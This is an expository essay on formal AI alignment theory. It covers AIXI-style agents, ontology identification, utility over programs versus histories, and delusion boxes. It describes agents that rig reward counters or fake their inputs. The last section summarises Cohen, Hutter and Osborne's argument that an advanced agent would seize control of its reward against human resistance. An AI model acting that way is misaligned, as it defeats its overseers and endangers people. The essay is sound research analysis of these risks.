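One remedy is to keep only hypotheses whose format the designers already know. Arbital examines this idea using a hypothetical agent called AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics.

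AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting every 6 whose list consists of exactly four 6s. A fixed rule converts the light that strikes a simulated webcam into predicted camera data, so the agent can discard universes whose predicted images are wrong. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected diamond count. In a universe made of such atoms, this agent would seem to maximize diamond.

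Now the agent runs in our universe and sees the results of quantum experiments. These results rule out all the straightforward atomic universes, which predict something else. But AIXI-atomic still has hypotheses left, because classical atoms can form a computer and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest remaining hypothesis is an enormous computer made of classical atoms that simulates a quantum universe and sends the results to the webcam.

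The diamonds around us would then be data in the computer's memory, and AIXI-atomic doesn't count data. Suppose the agent can either run a press that turns a tonne of graphite into diamond or send a strange series of signals. In all but a millionth of the remaining weight, neither action changes the number of 6s with four 6s around them. In that last millionth, the signals cause someone outside the simulation to make 1,000 atoms of diamond.

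| Action | Diamond atoms made in our universe | Expected gain for AIXI-atomic |
|---|---|---|
| run the press | about $5\times10^{28}$ | 0 |
| send the signals | 0 | 0.001 |

The agent sends the signals. Arbital says it is not obvious what such an agent would do in practice. In an online discussion of similar failures, one participant argued that an agent with almost no influence over what it values would still act, perhaps by gathering resources to find out whether it had any influence.

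AIXI-atomic gives quantum universes no weight whatsoever. It would act the same way if it believed in them but assigned them all the same utility. Let *w* be their combined weight and *c* their utility. The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$c\,w+\sum_{q\ \text{atomic}}w_q\,u(q,\pi).$$

The term $c\,w$ is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect the agent's choice, even if $w$ is 0.999999. The choice depends only on the improbable worlds in which atoms are fundamental and a computer fakes the evidence for quantum physics. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about diamond made of *fundamental* carbon.

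Nobody today would make this mistake, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. Designers who limited the agent's hypotheses to present-day physics would be assuming that no more fundamental physics exists.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. An AI would similarly have to redefine the terms of its utility function so that they still refer to the intended things after its model has changed. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it.

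This view is slightly unfair to an earlier attempt, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which considers an agent that replaces its model with a better one and finds that its goal is undefined in the new terms. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids this problem because its set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it comes to believe, but he wants an agent whose goal is about the world itself.

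His method works on models with finitely many hidden states. Actions move the model between states, and each state produces observations, both with certain probabilities. He looks for a map $\phi$ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. If $\phi$ spreads a new state over several old ones, the new state gets the average of their utilities.

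To choose the map, he also looks for one in the opposite direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model imitate the other. One should be able to translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and get about what the new model predicts. Let $T^x$ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action *x*, and *A* its table of observation probabilities. De Blanc picks the maps that make the following total as small as possible:

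$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the tables impossible to multiply. The version here follows his description in words.)

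He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found this map as its best result:

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
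|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about evenly | 3 | 4 |

The old right end corresponds to the new right end, so the agent goes where one would expect. If its goal had been to stand at the third of the four locations, the same map would give the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5. It is hard to say whether that is correct, because "third" in the old goal could mean third from the left or second from the right.

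De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. One reader raised a further difficulty, using the example of an agent that wants to reach the far end of a line of ten positions, which turns out to have a hundred. If each new position maps to a single old one, most of the agent's steps add no utility. Another reader answered that de Blanc's maps can be probabilistic, so utility could rise smoothly.

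In his more ambitious proposal for practical use, programmers would write a utility function for one model they understand, and an automatic procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. For AIXI, this procedure would supply the function missing from the formula. However, the method relies on two models of the same reality having a similar structure. A model based on atoms and a program that consults a simulated civilization are not as similar as corridors with four and five locations.

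The corridor may also be an unusually easy case. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the problem covers several problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. In some of them, as in the corridor, the new model is finer or coarser than the old one. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably meet such changes long before it discovers new physics. It might think about a whole wing when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. Nobody has a formal theory of how an agent should reason with models at several levels of detail.

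Some cases need a decision as well as a translation. Once a diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal written before the discovery of neutrons doesn't specify whether it counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but he had already chosen that answer when he wrote the definition. Arbital compares the choice to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, which people cannot answer just by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

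### The argument that utility functions must be learned

Given these difficulties, perhaps nobody should try to write the function by hand. In 2022 an AI researcher argued that agents modelled on AIXI depend on a built-in function that assigns a consistent value to any state of the world, and that designers will never be able to supply one for complex goals. He admitted he could not prove this, so he tried to design such a function for paperclips and described where he got stuck.

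The utility function needs an input. If the input is the agent's observations, paperclips that are out of view don't count, so the agent will keep looking at the paperclips it has instead of making more. If the input is the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, the function stops working when learning changes the format of that estimate. The designers would also have to understand a superintelligence's internal representations before it existed. He concluded that they will have to train the utility function on examples, much as they train the rest of the system.

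A trained utility function makes mistakes, and a planning agent will tend to find them. If the function wrongly gives a high value to one plan in a million, an agent that searches a billion plans will come across about a thousand such plans. The researcher thought this might make the agent's behavior incoherent and so limit its power. One reader answered that optimal decisions are coherent under *any* utility function, so an agent with a broken one would probably pursue some bizarre goal competently. The reader gave the example of a utility function that had come to depend directly on sensor inputs, which would make the agent AIXI with a suitable reward. The reader seems to be right, at least about ideal agents.

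Training doesn't remove the need for an input either. A network that has learned one model of the world could be trained to recognize paperclips in that model. But AIXI has infinitely many models in unrelated formats, and examples from one don't show where paperclips are represented in another. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect real systems to have learned goals, but it doesn't provide a way to give AIXI a goal about paperclips.

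### Hypotheses that designers can read

AIXI-atomic failed because its language was too narrow to describe the world. AIXI's language allows any program as an explanation, which makes it too broad for its designers to read. Arbital describes the search for a language in between, made of objects, causes and categories, that would restrict which programs count as explanations but still account for any computable series of percepts. Its deliberately unrealistic example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how each variable influences others from one moment to the next. A utility function can refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond in such a network, but not in an arbitrary program.

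With luck, the hypothesis that best predicts the percepts will already have a category for diamond, even if it is one of a great many. The designers could find it by description, much as Hibbard proposed, by searching for a thing made of six each of three smaller things and bonded to four others of its kind. They could repeat the search whenever the hypothesis changed.

But if the language is general, the same problem returns, because a network could simulate a program written in an unreadable format and use its predictions. The shorter hypothesis gets more weight. Suppose the best readable description of the world takes 1,000 bits, the best unreadable one takes 900, and running the unreadable format inside the network takes another 200. The readable hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter and has $2^{100}$ times the weight. If running the unreadable format took only 50 bits, the unreadable hypothesis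 would have $2^{50}$ times the weight. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for our universe.

One commenter on Arbital's page thought the whole problem was an artefact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to specify a model of the world and define diamond in it by hand. The commenter suggested that an AI could instead learn from its perceptions what people mean by a word, and that its method would presumably keep working as its understanding of physics improved. Six months later the commenter still held this view and reported that Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. It is reasonable to expect the method to keep working, since people still talk about diamonds without trouble after they learn about nuclei. But the idea is not yet a formula, and the commenter agreed that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the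 world.

### Goals defined by the causes of observations

When a teacher shows an AI a strawberry, the AI receives a pattern of pixels. Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* that the teacher means a certain *cause* of the pixels is a strawberry. As a first step, he asks for an algorithm that learns a concept of the cause from examples and pursues the real object even though it could fool its own senses.

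The pixels have many causes, including the strawberry, the lens, the light and the teacher who put the strawberry there. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to define precisely which cause a goal should refer to. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

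In a thought experiment, scientists who do not know the rules have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 percent of time steps, but this happens a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider. They train a model to predict the sensors and look inside it for an explanation of the correlation. One simple explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and nothing gets in their way. In a new case, the scientists can check whether both happened. If so, the readings came from a glider.

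A more complicated explanation might also cover rare mechanisms that only look like gliders to the sensors. ARC therefore holds that a new case may not be a glider if even one explanation accounts for, say, 99.9 percent of the correlation in the training data without covering that case. By the same test, a laboratory imitation of a strawberry isn't a strawberry, even if no human could tell the difference. A goal about the world needs this protection against faked percepts.

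The ARC condition that provides this protection also implies that a perfect atomic replica of a strawberry isn't a strawberry, and neither is one grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome. The post says this first seemed like a bug and later seemed like the right behavior. It would be a problem for a diamond maximizer, which would have to make diamond in ways that no training example showed. If the test rejects anything with a new kind of origin, the agent gets no credit for most of what it could make. ARC suggests picking out the *latest* common cause of the observations, so that an object's earlier history no longer matters, but is not sure whether this will work.

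Universal agents face an additional problem, which Arbital credits to Christiano. Their hypotheses include distant superintelligences that simulate many copies of the agent. If the agent cannot tell itself apart from those copies, the most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds could be whatever the superintelligences choose, and its goal would then refer to part of a superintelligence's computer.

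*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee translation between two models of the same observations. Suppose someone tosses a coin and prints the result on two tickets, each with its own random serial number. Either ticket reveals the toss, and once the toss is known, the tickets carry no further information about each other. This makes the toss an exact "natural latent". With two variables, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of the first variable always equals some function of the second, and the variables are independent given that shared value.

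Such latents do not always exist. If the printer gets each result wrong one time in ten, no informative function of one ticket always agrees with a function of the other. Two piles of fifty tickets would come much closer to agreeing, because the majority result in one pile would almost always match the majority result in the other. Interesting cases in practice are usually approximate in this way.

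This result gives some reason to hope that different models will share a concept of diamond, since a diamond affects many things around it. But a natural latent can be computed, at least approximately, from the variables that define it. If those variables are the agent's own percepts, a goal about the latent is close to a goal about the percepts, and a delusion box could satisfy it. To avoid this, the variables would have to be parts of the world, such as different regions of a crystal, and someone would first have to find those parts in the program.

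Another recent proposal, posted online, would restrict the agent's hypotheses to those whose inner structure resembles simple patterns in its sensory data. The author listed several missing pieces, including a way to match an object in one model with the same object in another.

### A function that exists and a function someone can write

None of these proposals yields a formula that finds diamond in an arbitrary program. That matters to a defender of the orthogonality thesis who wants to display a universal agent with a goal about diamond, but less to one who claims only that such an agent is possible. A mathematical function is just an assignment of values, and it can exist even if no one can describe it. If there is a correct amount of diamond for every program and every series of actions, then the function that assigns those amounts exists, and so does the agent that maximizes a suitably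 bounded and continuous version of it.

The diamond function has no exact definition, so its defender has to argue that it exists without writing it down. AIXI is not a close precedent for this, because although nobody can run AIXI, one line defines its actions exactly.

For agents with limits like those of AIXItl, the function might even be computable. There are about $2\times10^{301}$ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so with a fixed lifetime and finitely many actions, the amounts of diamond would form a finite table. A program can in principle contain any finite table. Bostrom's thesis seems to require nothing more, because it concerns only what could in principle be combined. Armstrong's restricted version excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and this table would take far more. His version would therefore require a reasonably short rule that generates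 the entries, although nobody would have to know the rule.

### Whether a program contains a definite amount of diamond

Both versions assume that the table's entries are correct. Here "contains diamond" means that there would be diamond if the world were as the program describes it. Two programs can respond identically to every series of actions even if one simulates a diamond press in detail and the other looks up each response in a list. For a lifetime of ten cycles with two possible actions in each, the list needs 2,046 entries. No experiment could rule out one of these programs without ruling out the other. Yet the first seems to contain diamond and the second doesn't seem to, so the amount of diamond must depend on what happens inside a program.

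Philosophers have had a similar debate about physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock carries out every simple computation, because one can pair the rock's successive states with those of the computation. The same reasoning applies to programs. Suppose a program's memory contains only the number of the current cycle, *n*, and we read *n* as "6*n* diamonds". The program then contains as much diamond as a press that makes six diamonds per cycle, and under another reading it contains a million times as much. If every reading is allowed, there is no fact about how much diamond a program contains.

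David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a pairing must also hold in situations that didn't occur. If the agent had left the press idle, the press would have made no diamonds, but the clock would have gone on counting. This requirement rules out the clock, but a program that only records the agent's actions could still meet it, because an elaborate enough reading of the record could include a calculation of what a press would have made. Chalmers dealt with a similar loophole by requiring separate parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object, with the right influences between them. A record of actions fails that requirement because it has no parts that correspond to individual carbon atoms.

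If one accepts his requirement, a program can't be said to contain any amount of diamond one likes. The requirement gives the right answer in the clear cases but leaves some others unresolved. In AIXI-atomic's leading hypothesis, the simulated diamonds inside the giant computer correspond to the diamonds around us, and the designers would want the agent to count them. They would not want it to count the diamonds in an equally detailed simulation of a diamond mine that it programs its delusion box to run. Both simulations have the right parts and both cause the agent's percepts, so the structure of the diamonds cannot distinguish the two cases, and whoever writes the goal has to choose which level of the world counts.

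Small disagreements about the count need not matter much if utility is bounded. Suppose utility always lies between 0 and 1, and two ways of counting agree on programs that have 99 percent of the weight. Any policy's expected utility then differs by at most 0.01 between the two counts, so the best policy under one comes within 0.02 of the highest expected utility possible under the other. The program that looks up its responses is a minor worry for the same reason. For 100 cycles, its list written out in full would have about $2.5\times10^{30}$ entries, which leaves the program with almost no weight.

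Programs that represent the same physics in different formats are harder to dismiss. They may be about equally long, and because they give the same outputs, no observation changes their relative weights. If two ways of counting give different results on such programs, they define different goals, and the agent could not learn from any observation which one its designers meant.

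## Whether goals about the world and goals about inputs lead to different behaviour

If an agent cannot learn from any observation how many paperclips there really are, giving it a goal about them may not change what it does. Two researchers who put utility functions into AIXI's formula in 2012 discussed part of this question online. One had proposed a utility function over histories, and the other had proposed one over programs and actions. Within a few messages, they found a way to convert the second kind into the first without changing the agent's choices.

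### Turning one utility function into the other

She liked his version because it matches how a person would write a utility function, by first working out how the world could have produced the observations and then judging that situation. But she thought it was a special case of her own, because one could value a history by adding up his utilities for all the programs that fit it.

He answered that she had left out the programs' weights. Without them, a far-fetched program counts as much as a likely one, and if infinitely many programs fit the history, the sum may be infinite. She replied that her formula already multiplied the value of each history by its probability, so adding the weights would count them twice. He conceded this but said the weights still had to go inside the sum, and that dividing by their total would correct the double counting, and she agreed.

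The result is an average. Let *h* be a complete history $a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m$, and let $W(h)$ be the total weight of the programs that fit it. The converted utility is

$$\bar u(h)=\frac{1}{W(h)}\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1\dots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}\;u(q,\,a_1\dots a_m).$$

Multiplying both sides by $W(h)$ shows why the choices stay the same. The right-hand side becomes the inner sum of his formula, and the left-hand side becomes $\bar u(h)\,W(h)$, the inner term of hers. These are equal for every complete history, and the maxima and sums in front of them are identical, so each action has the same value under both formulas. This requires a fixed lifetime, a fixed prior and a bounded utility function. The agent doesn't need to recalculate $\bar u$ as it learns, because a complete history is already inconsistent with every program the agent will ever rule out.

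The division matters whenever an action can lead to several percepts. Suppose a new machine makes 9 clips and then lights a green or a red lamp with equal probability, while the old machine makes 6 clips and lights nothing. At 0.1 per clip, the new machine is worth 0.9 and the old one 0.6. If someone weights the programs but forgets to divide, each lamp's history gets a value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which the formula multiplies by 0.5 again. The two histories together then contribute only 0.45, so the agent keeps the old machine because of lamps that have no effect on the number of clips.

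The other direction needs no conversion, because a program and a series of actions already determine the history. In a follow-up post, *Save the princess*, she proved both directions as a lemma and concluded that the two kinds of function have equal expressive power.

This is consistent with the fact that no function of the history can distinguish a full tray from an empty one behind a stuck counter. The converted utility gives both worlds the same value, an average of their original values, and so loses information about which is better. But the agent can only choose between actions, and the average is enough for that choice.

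### Two programs behind one counter

Suppose the agent in the paperclip factory knows that the counter will show 6 after "make" and 10 after "rig". It is unsure only about the clips, because two programs remain. In program A, rigging makes no clips. In program B, the lever that disturbs the counter also speeds up the machine, so rigging really makes 10 clips. Program B is two bits longer than program A, so it has a quarter of A's weight and a probability of 0.2.

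| Action | Counter | Clips in A (0.8) | Clips in B (0.2) | Reward | Converted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| rig | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last entry is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1. The reward maximizer rigs the counter, and the agent with the converted utility makes clips. They have the same beliefs and expect the same readings, so the difference in their behavior comes entirely from their goals.

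If program B has probability *p*, the converted utility of "rig" is *p*, and the choice changes when *p* rises above 0.6. With *p* at 0.7, both agents pull the lever. An observer who saw only that could not tell which agent cared about clips, although one of them would stop as soon as it learned that A was true.

Designers who write a history utility by hand tend to imagine one explanation for a history and assign the value that would be right if that explanation were true. Someone who assumes that a reading of 10 means ten clips will give the history with "rig" a 1, whereas the converted function averages over the explanations and gives it 0.2. The title of *Save the princess* comes from an example of this mistake. Designers reward a sequence of events because they picture the agent rescuing a damsel in distress, but the agent is much more likely to produce that sequence by playing *Super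 Mario*.

### Why a function of the percepts is not enough

The conversion produces a function of the whole history, including the agent's actions, and a function of the percepts alone can't replace it. Suppose the agent also has a third action, "fast", which makes 10 clips in both programs and produces an accurate reading of 10. An agent that wants clips ranks "fast" above "make" and "make" above "rig". No function *f* of the counter reading can give this ranking, because putting "fast" above "make" requires $f(10)>f(6)$, while putting "make" above "rig" requires $f(6)>f(10)$.

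Whether a goal about the world leads to different behaviour depends on what it is compared with. No goal about inputs will reproduce the behaviour of an agent that wants clips, but a goal about histories can reproduce it exactly, as long as the prior stays fixed.

*Model-based Utility Functions* makes the same distinction. Its learning agent does not use the delusion box, while Ring and Orseau had argued that three of their four agents would. Hibbard explains that the results don't conflict, because the goal-driven agents in the earlier argument get their utility from observations only, and his gets it from both observations and actions. He adds that if utility did not depend on actions, the agent could not account for how switching on the box will stop it from seeing the world. His utility formula is an average like $\bar u$, but it is taken over the hidden states of one program instead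 of over all the programs that fit.

Any agent has to choose by its own estimates, whatever it wants. An agent that wanted the estimate itself to be high would gain by deceiving itself, but an agent with the converted utility $\bar u$ does not. One could still object that this agent cares only about its own beliefs, since $\bar u$ depends only on the history, but that objection seems to confuse the estimate with the quantity being estimated.

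### What a faked input is worth

Suppose the agent has pulled the lever once and can point a camera at the tray. An unaltered image will show ten clips with probability 0.2, which raises the converted utility to 1, and an empty tray with probability 0.8, which lowers it to 0. The average is 0.2, the same as before the agent looked. Now suppose the agent uses a delusion box to display ten clips instead. Programs A and B both predict that image, so neither loses weight, and the utility stays at 0.2.

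The general rule follows from the definition. Averaged over the percepts that might follow an action, the converted utility equals the utility that the agent expects from that action across its programs:

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid h\,a)\;\bar u(h\,a\,o)=\sum_{q}P(q\mid h)\;u(q,\,h\,a).$$

Here the history *h* is one cycle short of complete, *a* is the last action, and $u(q,\,h\,a)$ is the utility of all the actions taken, including *a*. The percepts no longer appear on the right-hand side. An action can raise the expected value only by leading to more clips in the programs the agent considers plausible. A picture can raise the actual value by changing what the agent believes, but if seeing the picture would raise the value, not seeing it must lower the value by enough that the two effects cancel on average.

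Accurate observations can still be useful for later decisions. Suppose the agent can spend one cycle on a test that makes no clips but reveals whether A or B is true. Afterwards it can pull the lever if B is true and choose "make" if A is true, which yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 clips per cycle on average. Over 100 cycles this comes to about 673 clips, against 600 without the test, and the test increases the expected total in any lifetime of at least nine cycles. The reward maximizer has no use for the test because it expects a reading of 10 from the lever under either program, so it would lose a cycle's reward to learn something that wouldn't change its choice.

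Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses himself as an example of the same attitude. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, which he values now. The pleasure he would get from the drug counts in its favour only if he values that pleasure now.

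False inputs can still mislead such an agent. If a stranger hangs a photograph of a full tray in front of the camera, and the agent's programs give little weight to that possibility, $\bar u$ will rise although the tray is empty. The agent is then mistaken about whether it has achieved its goal. It would not hire the stranger to do this, because the hiring would be part of its history and the picture would no longer be evidence that the tray is full. Hibbard accepts that the approach relies on an accurate model, and he thinks an inaccurate one leads to simpler disasters than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

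### Where the two kinds of function still come apart

The equivalence holds only for a given prior. On another universal machine, program B might be one bit shorter than program A instead of two bits longer. Program B would then have a probability of two thirds, and an agent that wanted clips would pull the lever. If designers had copied the old converted function into the agent as a fixed table of numbers, the history with "rig" would still be worth 0.2, and the agent would keep choosing "make" despite its new prior. The same goal of making clips therefore corresponds to a different history utility for each prior. This is a good reason to describe such an agent as wanting clips, even though a function over histories can account for everything it does.

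The function over programs can also be easier to compute. *Save the princess* notes that the average $\bar u$ requires dividing by $W(h)$, which nobody can compute. Suppose a search through the programs first finds one that fits the history, with weight 0.1 and utility 1, so the estimate of $\bar u$ is 1. Later it finds a second, with weight 0.3 and utility 0, and the estimate drops to 0.25. Even if someone can approximate each program's utility from below, with estimates that only rise, the estimates of the average can fall. For this reason, the paper tentatively prefers the function over programs.

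When the agent's lifetime is unlimited, converting a goal can also remove a guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose that in some programs the tray is full from the start and a lamp eventually comes on, while in the others the tray is empty and the lamp never comes on. A history in which the lamp comes on has a converted utility of 1, whether that happens in cycle 10, 100 or 1,000. The later it comes on, the longer the history matches the one in which the lamp stays dark forever, which has a utility of 0. The converted function is therefore not continuous, so Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists does not apply to it. The original function over programs does meet the condition in the 2012 construction, because the utility in each program is the same whatever the agent does.

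He raised a more basic concern about how *Save the princess* sets up the hypotheses. She had replaced deterministic programs with probability distributions over percepts and thought the two forms of AIXI were pretty much equivalent, which they are for prediction. But he wanted an agent to be able to care about, say, a machine printing zeros on a part of its tape that the agent never sees, and a distribution over percepts doesn't include the tape. Programs A and B make the same predictions, so they become a single hypothesis when represented as distributions, and that hypothesis contains no information about clips. Someone could still give it a utility of 0.2 after "rig", but they would first have to work out the number from A and B.

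Another reader pointed to a risk that affects the clip maker more than the reward maximizer. If the real world is too complex for any of the agent's programs, the agent will rely on approximations, which are selected for how well they predict percepts. A program can predict percepts perfectly even if it contains the wrong number of clips. The reward maximizer is less affected because its reward is part of its percepts, so programs that get the reward wrong lose weight. The objection applies most clearly when the environment is at least as complex as the agent, since AIXI's theory assumes that one of the agent's programs describes the environment correctly.

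### Who has to find the delusion boxes

She had objected that someone would still have to specify which programs contain delusion boxes and self-deceived agents. When he asked what she meant, she dropped the point about self-deceived agents, because AIXI's formalism places the agent outside its environment, so no program describes the agent's own mind. But she argued that the original problem remained, because correctly valuing a combination of program and actions still required knowing whether it contained a delusion box.

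He thought AIXI would handle this easily. Some programs communicate with the agent just as another program does while doing something else in the background, and AIXI considers both. Programs A and B are such a pair. After "rig", the tray stays empty in A, but A sends the agent the same reading as B, and the agent gives each program its proper weight.

His answer deals with belief, but she asked about value. The prior supplies the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 without any help from the designers, but the 0 and the 10 come from the utility function. If that function counts a display of clips in program A as clips, it will assign 10 there as well. The converted utility of "rig" will then be 1, the same as its reward, and the agent will rig the counter. So her problem remains until someone can write a correct rule for counting clips.

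*Save the princess* proves that a universal agent will not build the delusion box if its designers specify its utility function well. The proof assumes that using the box is a single action, available only in the last cycle, and that the designers were "smart enough to identify" the environments in which the action has this effect and gave it a utility of 0 in all of them. The agent then takes the action only if it does enough good in the other environments. This is the calculation with the threshold of 0.6, where A is the environment that has a box and B is the one that doesn't.

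Assigning a utility of 0 to every use of a box is a blunter rule than counting clips. Suppose an action faked the camera image but also made 9 real clips. An agent that counted clips would choose this action, with a utility of 0.9, over "make", with a utility of 0.6. An agent that assigned 0 to every use of a box would choose "make" and produce only 6 clips, even though the false image did no harm.

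### Two meanings of a reward parameter

The conversion also helps with the claim, found in loose versions of the orthogonality argument, that one can give AIXI any goal by setting its reward parameter. AIXI as Hutter defines it has no such parameter. Genewein and colleagues explain that the agent starts out knowing neither the reward function nor how the environment behaves, and that the universal prior covers both, with simpler reward functions more likely. The environment sends rewards as numbers, and the agent has to learn what produces them.

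But a reward could also be something the agent calculates for itself. Neither researcher derived the following result, which needs only the cancelling sum that Bowling and colleagues used for utilities over histories. Let $h_t$ be the history up to cycle *t*, and let $\bar u(h_t)$ be one tenth of the number of clips made so far, averaged over the programs that fit $h_t$. In each cycle the agent credits itself with the change,

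$$r_t=\bar u(h_t)-\bar u(h_{t-1}).$$

These changes add up to the utility itself, since there are no clips at the start:

$$r_1+\dots+r_m=\bar u(h_m)-\bar u(h_0)=\bar u(h_m).$$

An agent that maximizes this sum of rewards also maximizes the converted utility, so it makes the same choices as an agent with the original goal about clips. The rewards can be negative, but adding the same constant to each would not change the agent's choices over a fixed lifetime.

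In the two-program example, let the agent pull the lever in the first cycle and inspect the tray in the second.

| Reward | Pull the lever | Inspect the tray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculated by the agent, A true | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| calculated by the agent, B true | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| sent by the counter, A or B true | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The evidence from an inspection corrects the calculated reward. Before the inspection, the expected change is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the agent can't gain reward on average just by inspecting, and a faked inspection earns it nothing.

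Setting the reward parameter is therefore enough to give the agent a goal about clips if "reward parameter" means a function that the agent applies to its own history, but not if it means a number that arrives with the percept. A function that the agent applies to each percept separately is not enough either, because it cannot rank "fast", "make" and "rig" correctly.

Where the reward is calculated matters even if the values are the same. Designers could calculate the same $r_t$ on a separate computer and send it to the agent as part of its percept. If nobody interfered, the agent would receive the same rewards it would have calculated itself. But it would now be maximizing the rewards it received through this channel, so a program in which it could alter the channel would give it a reason to try.

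Some disagreement about reward maximizers probably comes from this ambiguity. One reader of *Save the princess* objected that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have blackmailed its programmers however much computing power it had. Deep Blue itself applied its scoring function to chess positions, and no move on the board could alter that function. The objection is fair for rewards in the first sense, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose reward comes from a counter in the factory.

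## What an agent can learn from reward about the goal behind it

People install a paperclip counter because they want paperclips, so rewards based on its readings provide some information about that goal. An agent could treat its rewards as evidence of the goal and pursue it, rather than seeking reward for its own sake. A reward signal could then give the agent a goal about the external world, but only if the rewards contain enough information about what its designers intended.

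### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent cannot learn the goal behind its rewards from the rewards themselves. Michael Cohen used an imaginary magic box to explain the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

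Cohen assumes a perfect box to set aside the worry that people might measure the wrong thing. The agent still has to learn what its rewards depend on, and at least two hypotheses fit its experience. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera reads. The two numbers have always matched so far, so both models explain the past rewards equally well.

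The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1, the number the camera films. The program reads whatever the camera films, so the agent receives 1 and rejects the distal model. The opposite result cannot occur, since every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the agent's data about its goal. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that they are satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute that.

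The interviewers asked whether designers could teach the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times themselves and marking those readings as false. Suppose they press a button whenever a reading doesn't count. Cohen answered that the proximal model would still fit the rewards with a small addition: the reward is what the camera sees, except while someone is pressing the button. Many such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it. He wants people to investigate this but doesn't claim it works.

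AIXI faces only part of this ambiguity because it is defined to maximize reward. For AIXI, the two models are just two environment programs that differ in how reward is produced. If AIXI believed the distal model, it would improve the world as a means to high reward. The ambiguity matters more for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal and treats rewards as information about it, as Cohen and colleagues describe their agent.

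### When a test is worth its cost

The argument that an advanced agent would run the test and act on the result depends on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not start out with a strong bias towards the distal model.
- Experiments cost it little.
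- It has enough possible actions that some way of seizing control of its reward, even against human resistance, probably exists.
- It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Only the first four assumptions bear on the agent's goal, by leading it to adopt the proximal model. The last two allow it to secure the camera for good. Cohen expects such an agent to put all the energy it can get into protecting its reward, while people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, he and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

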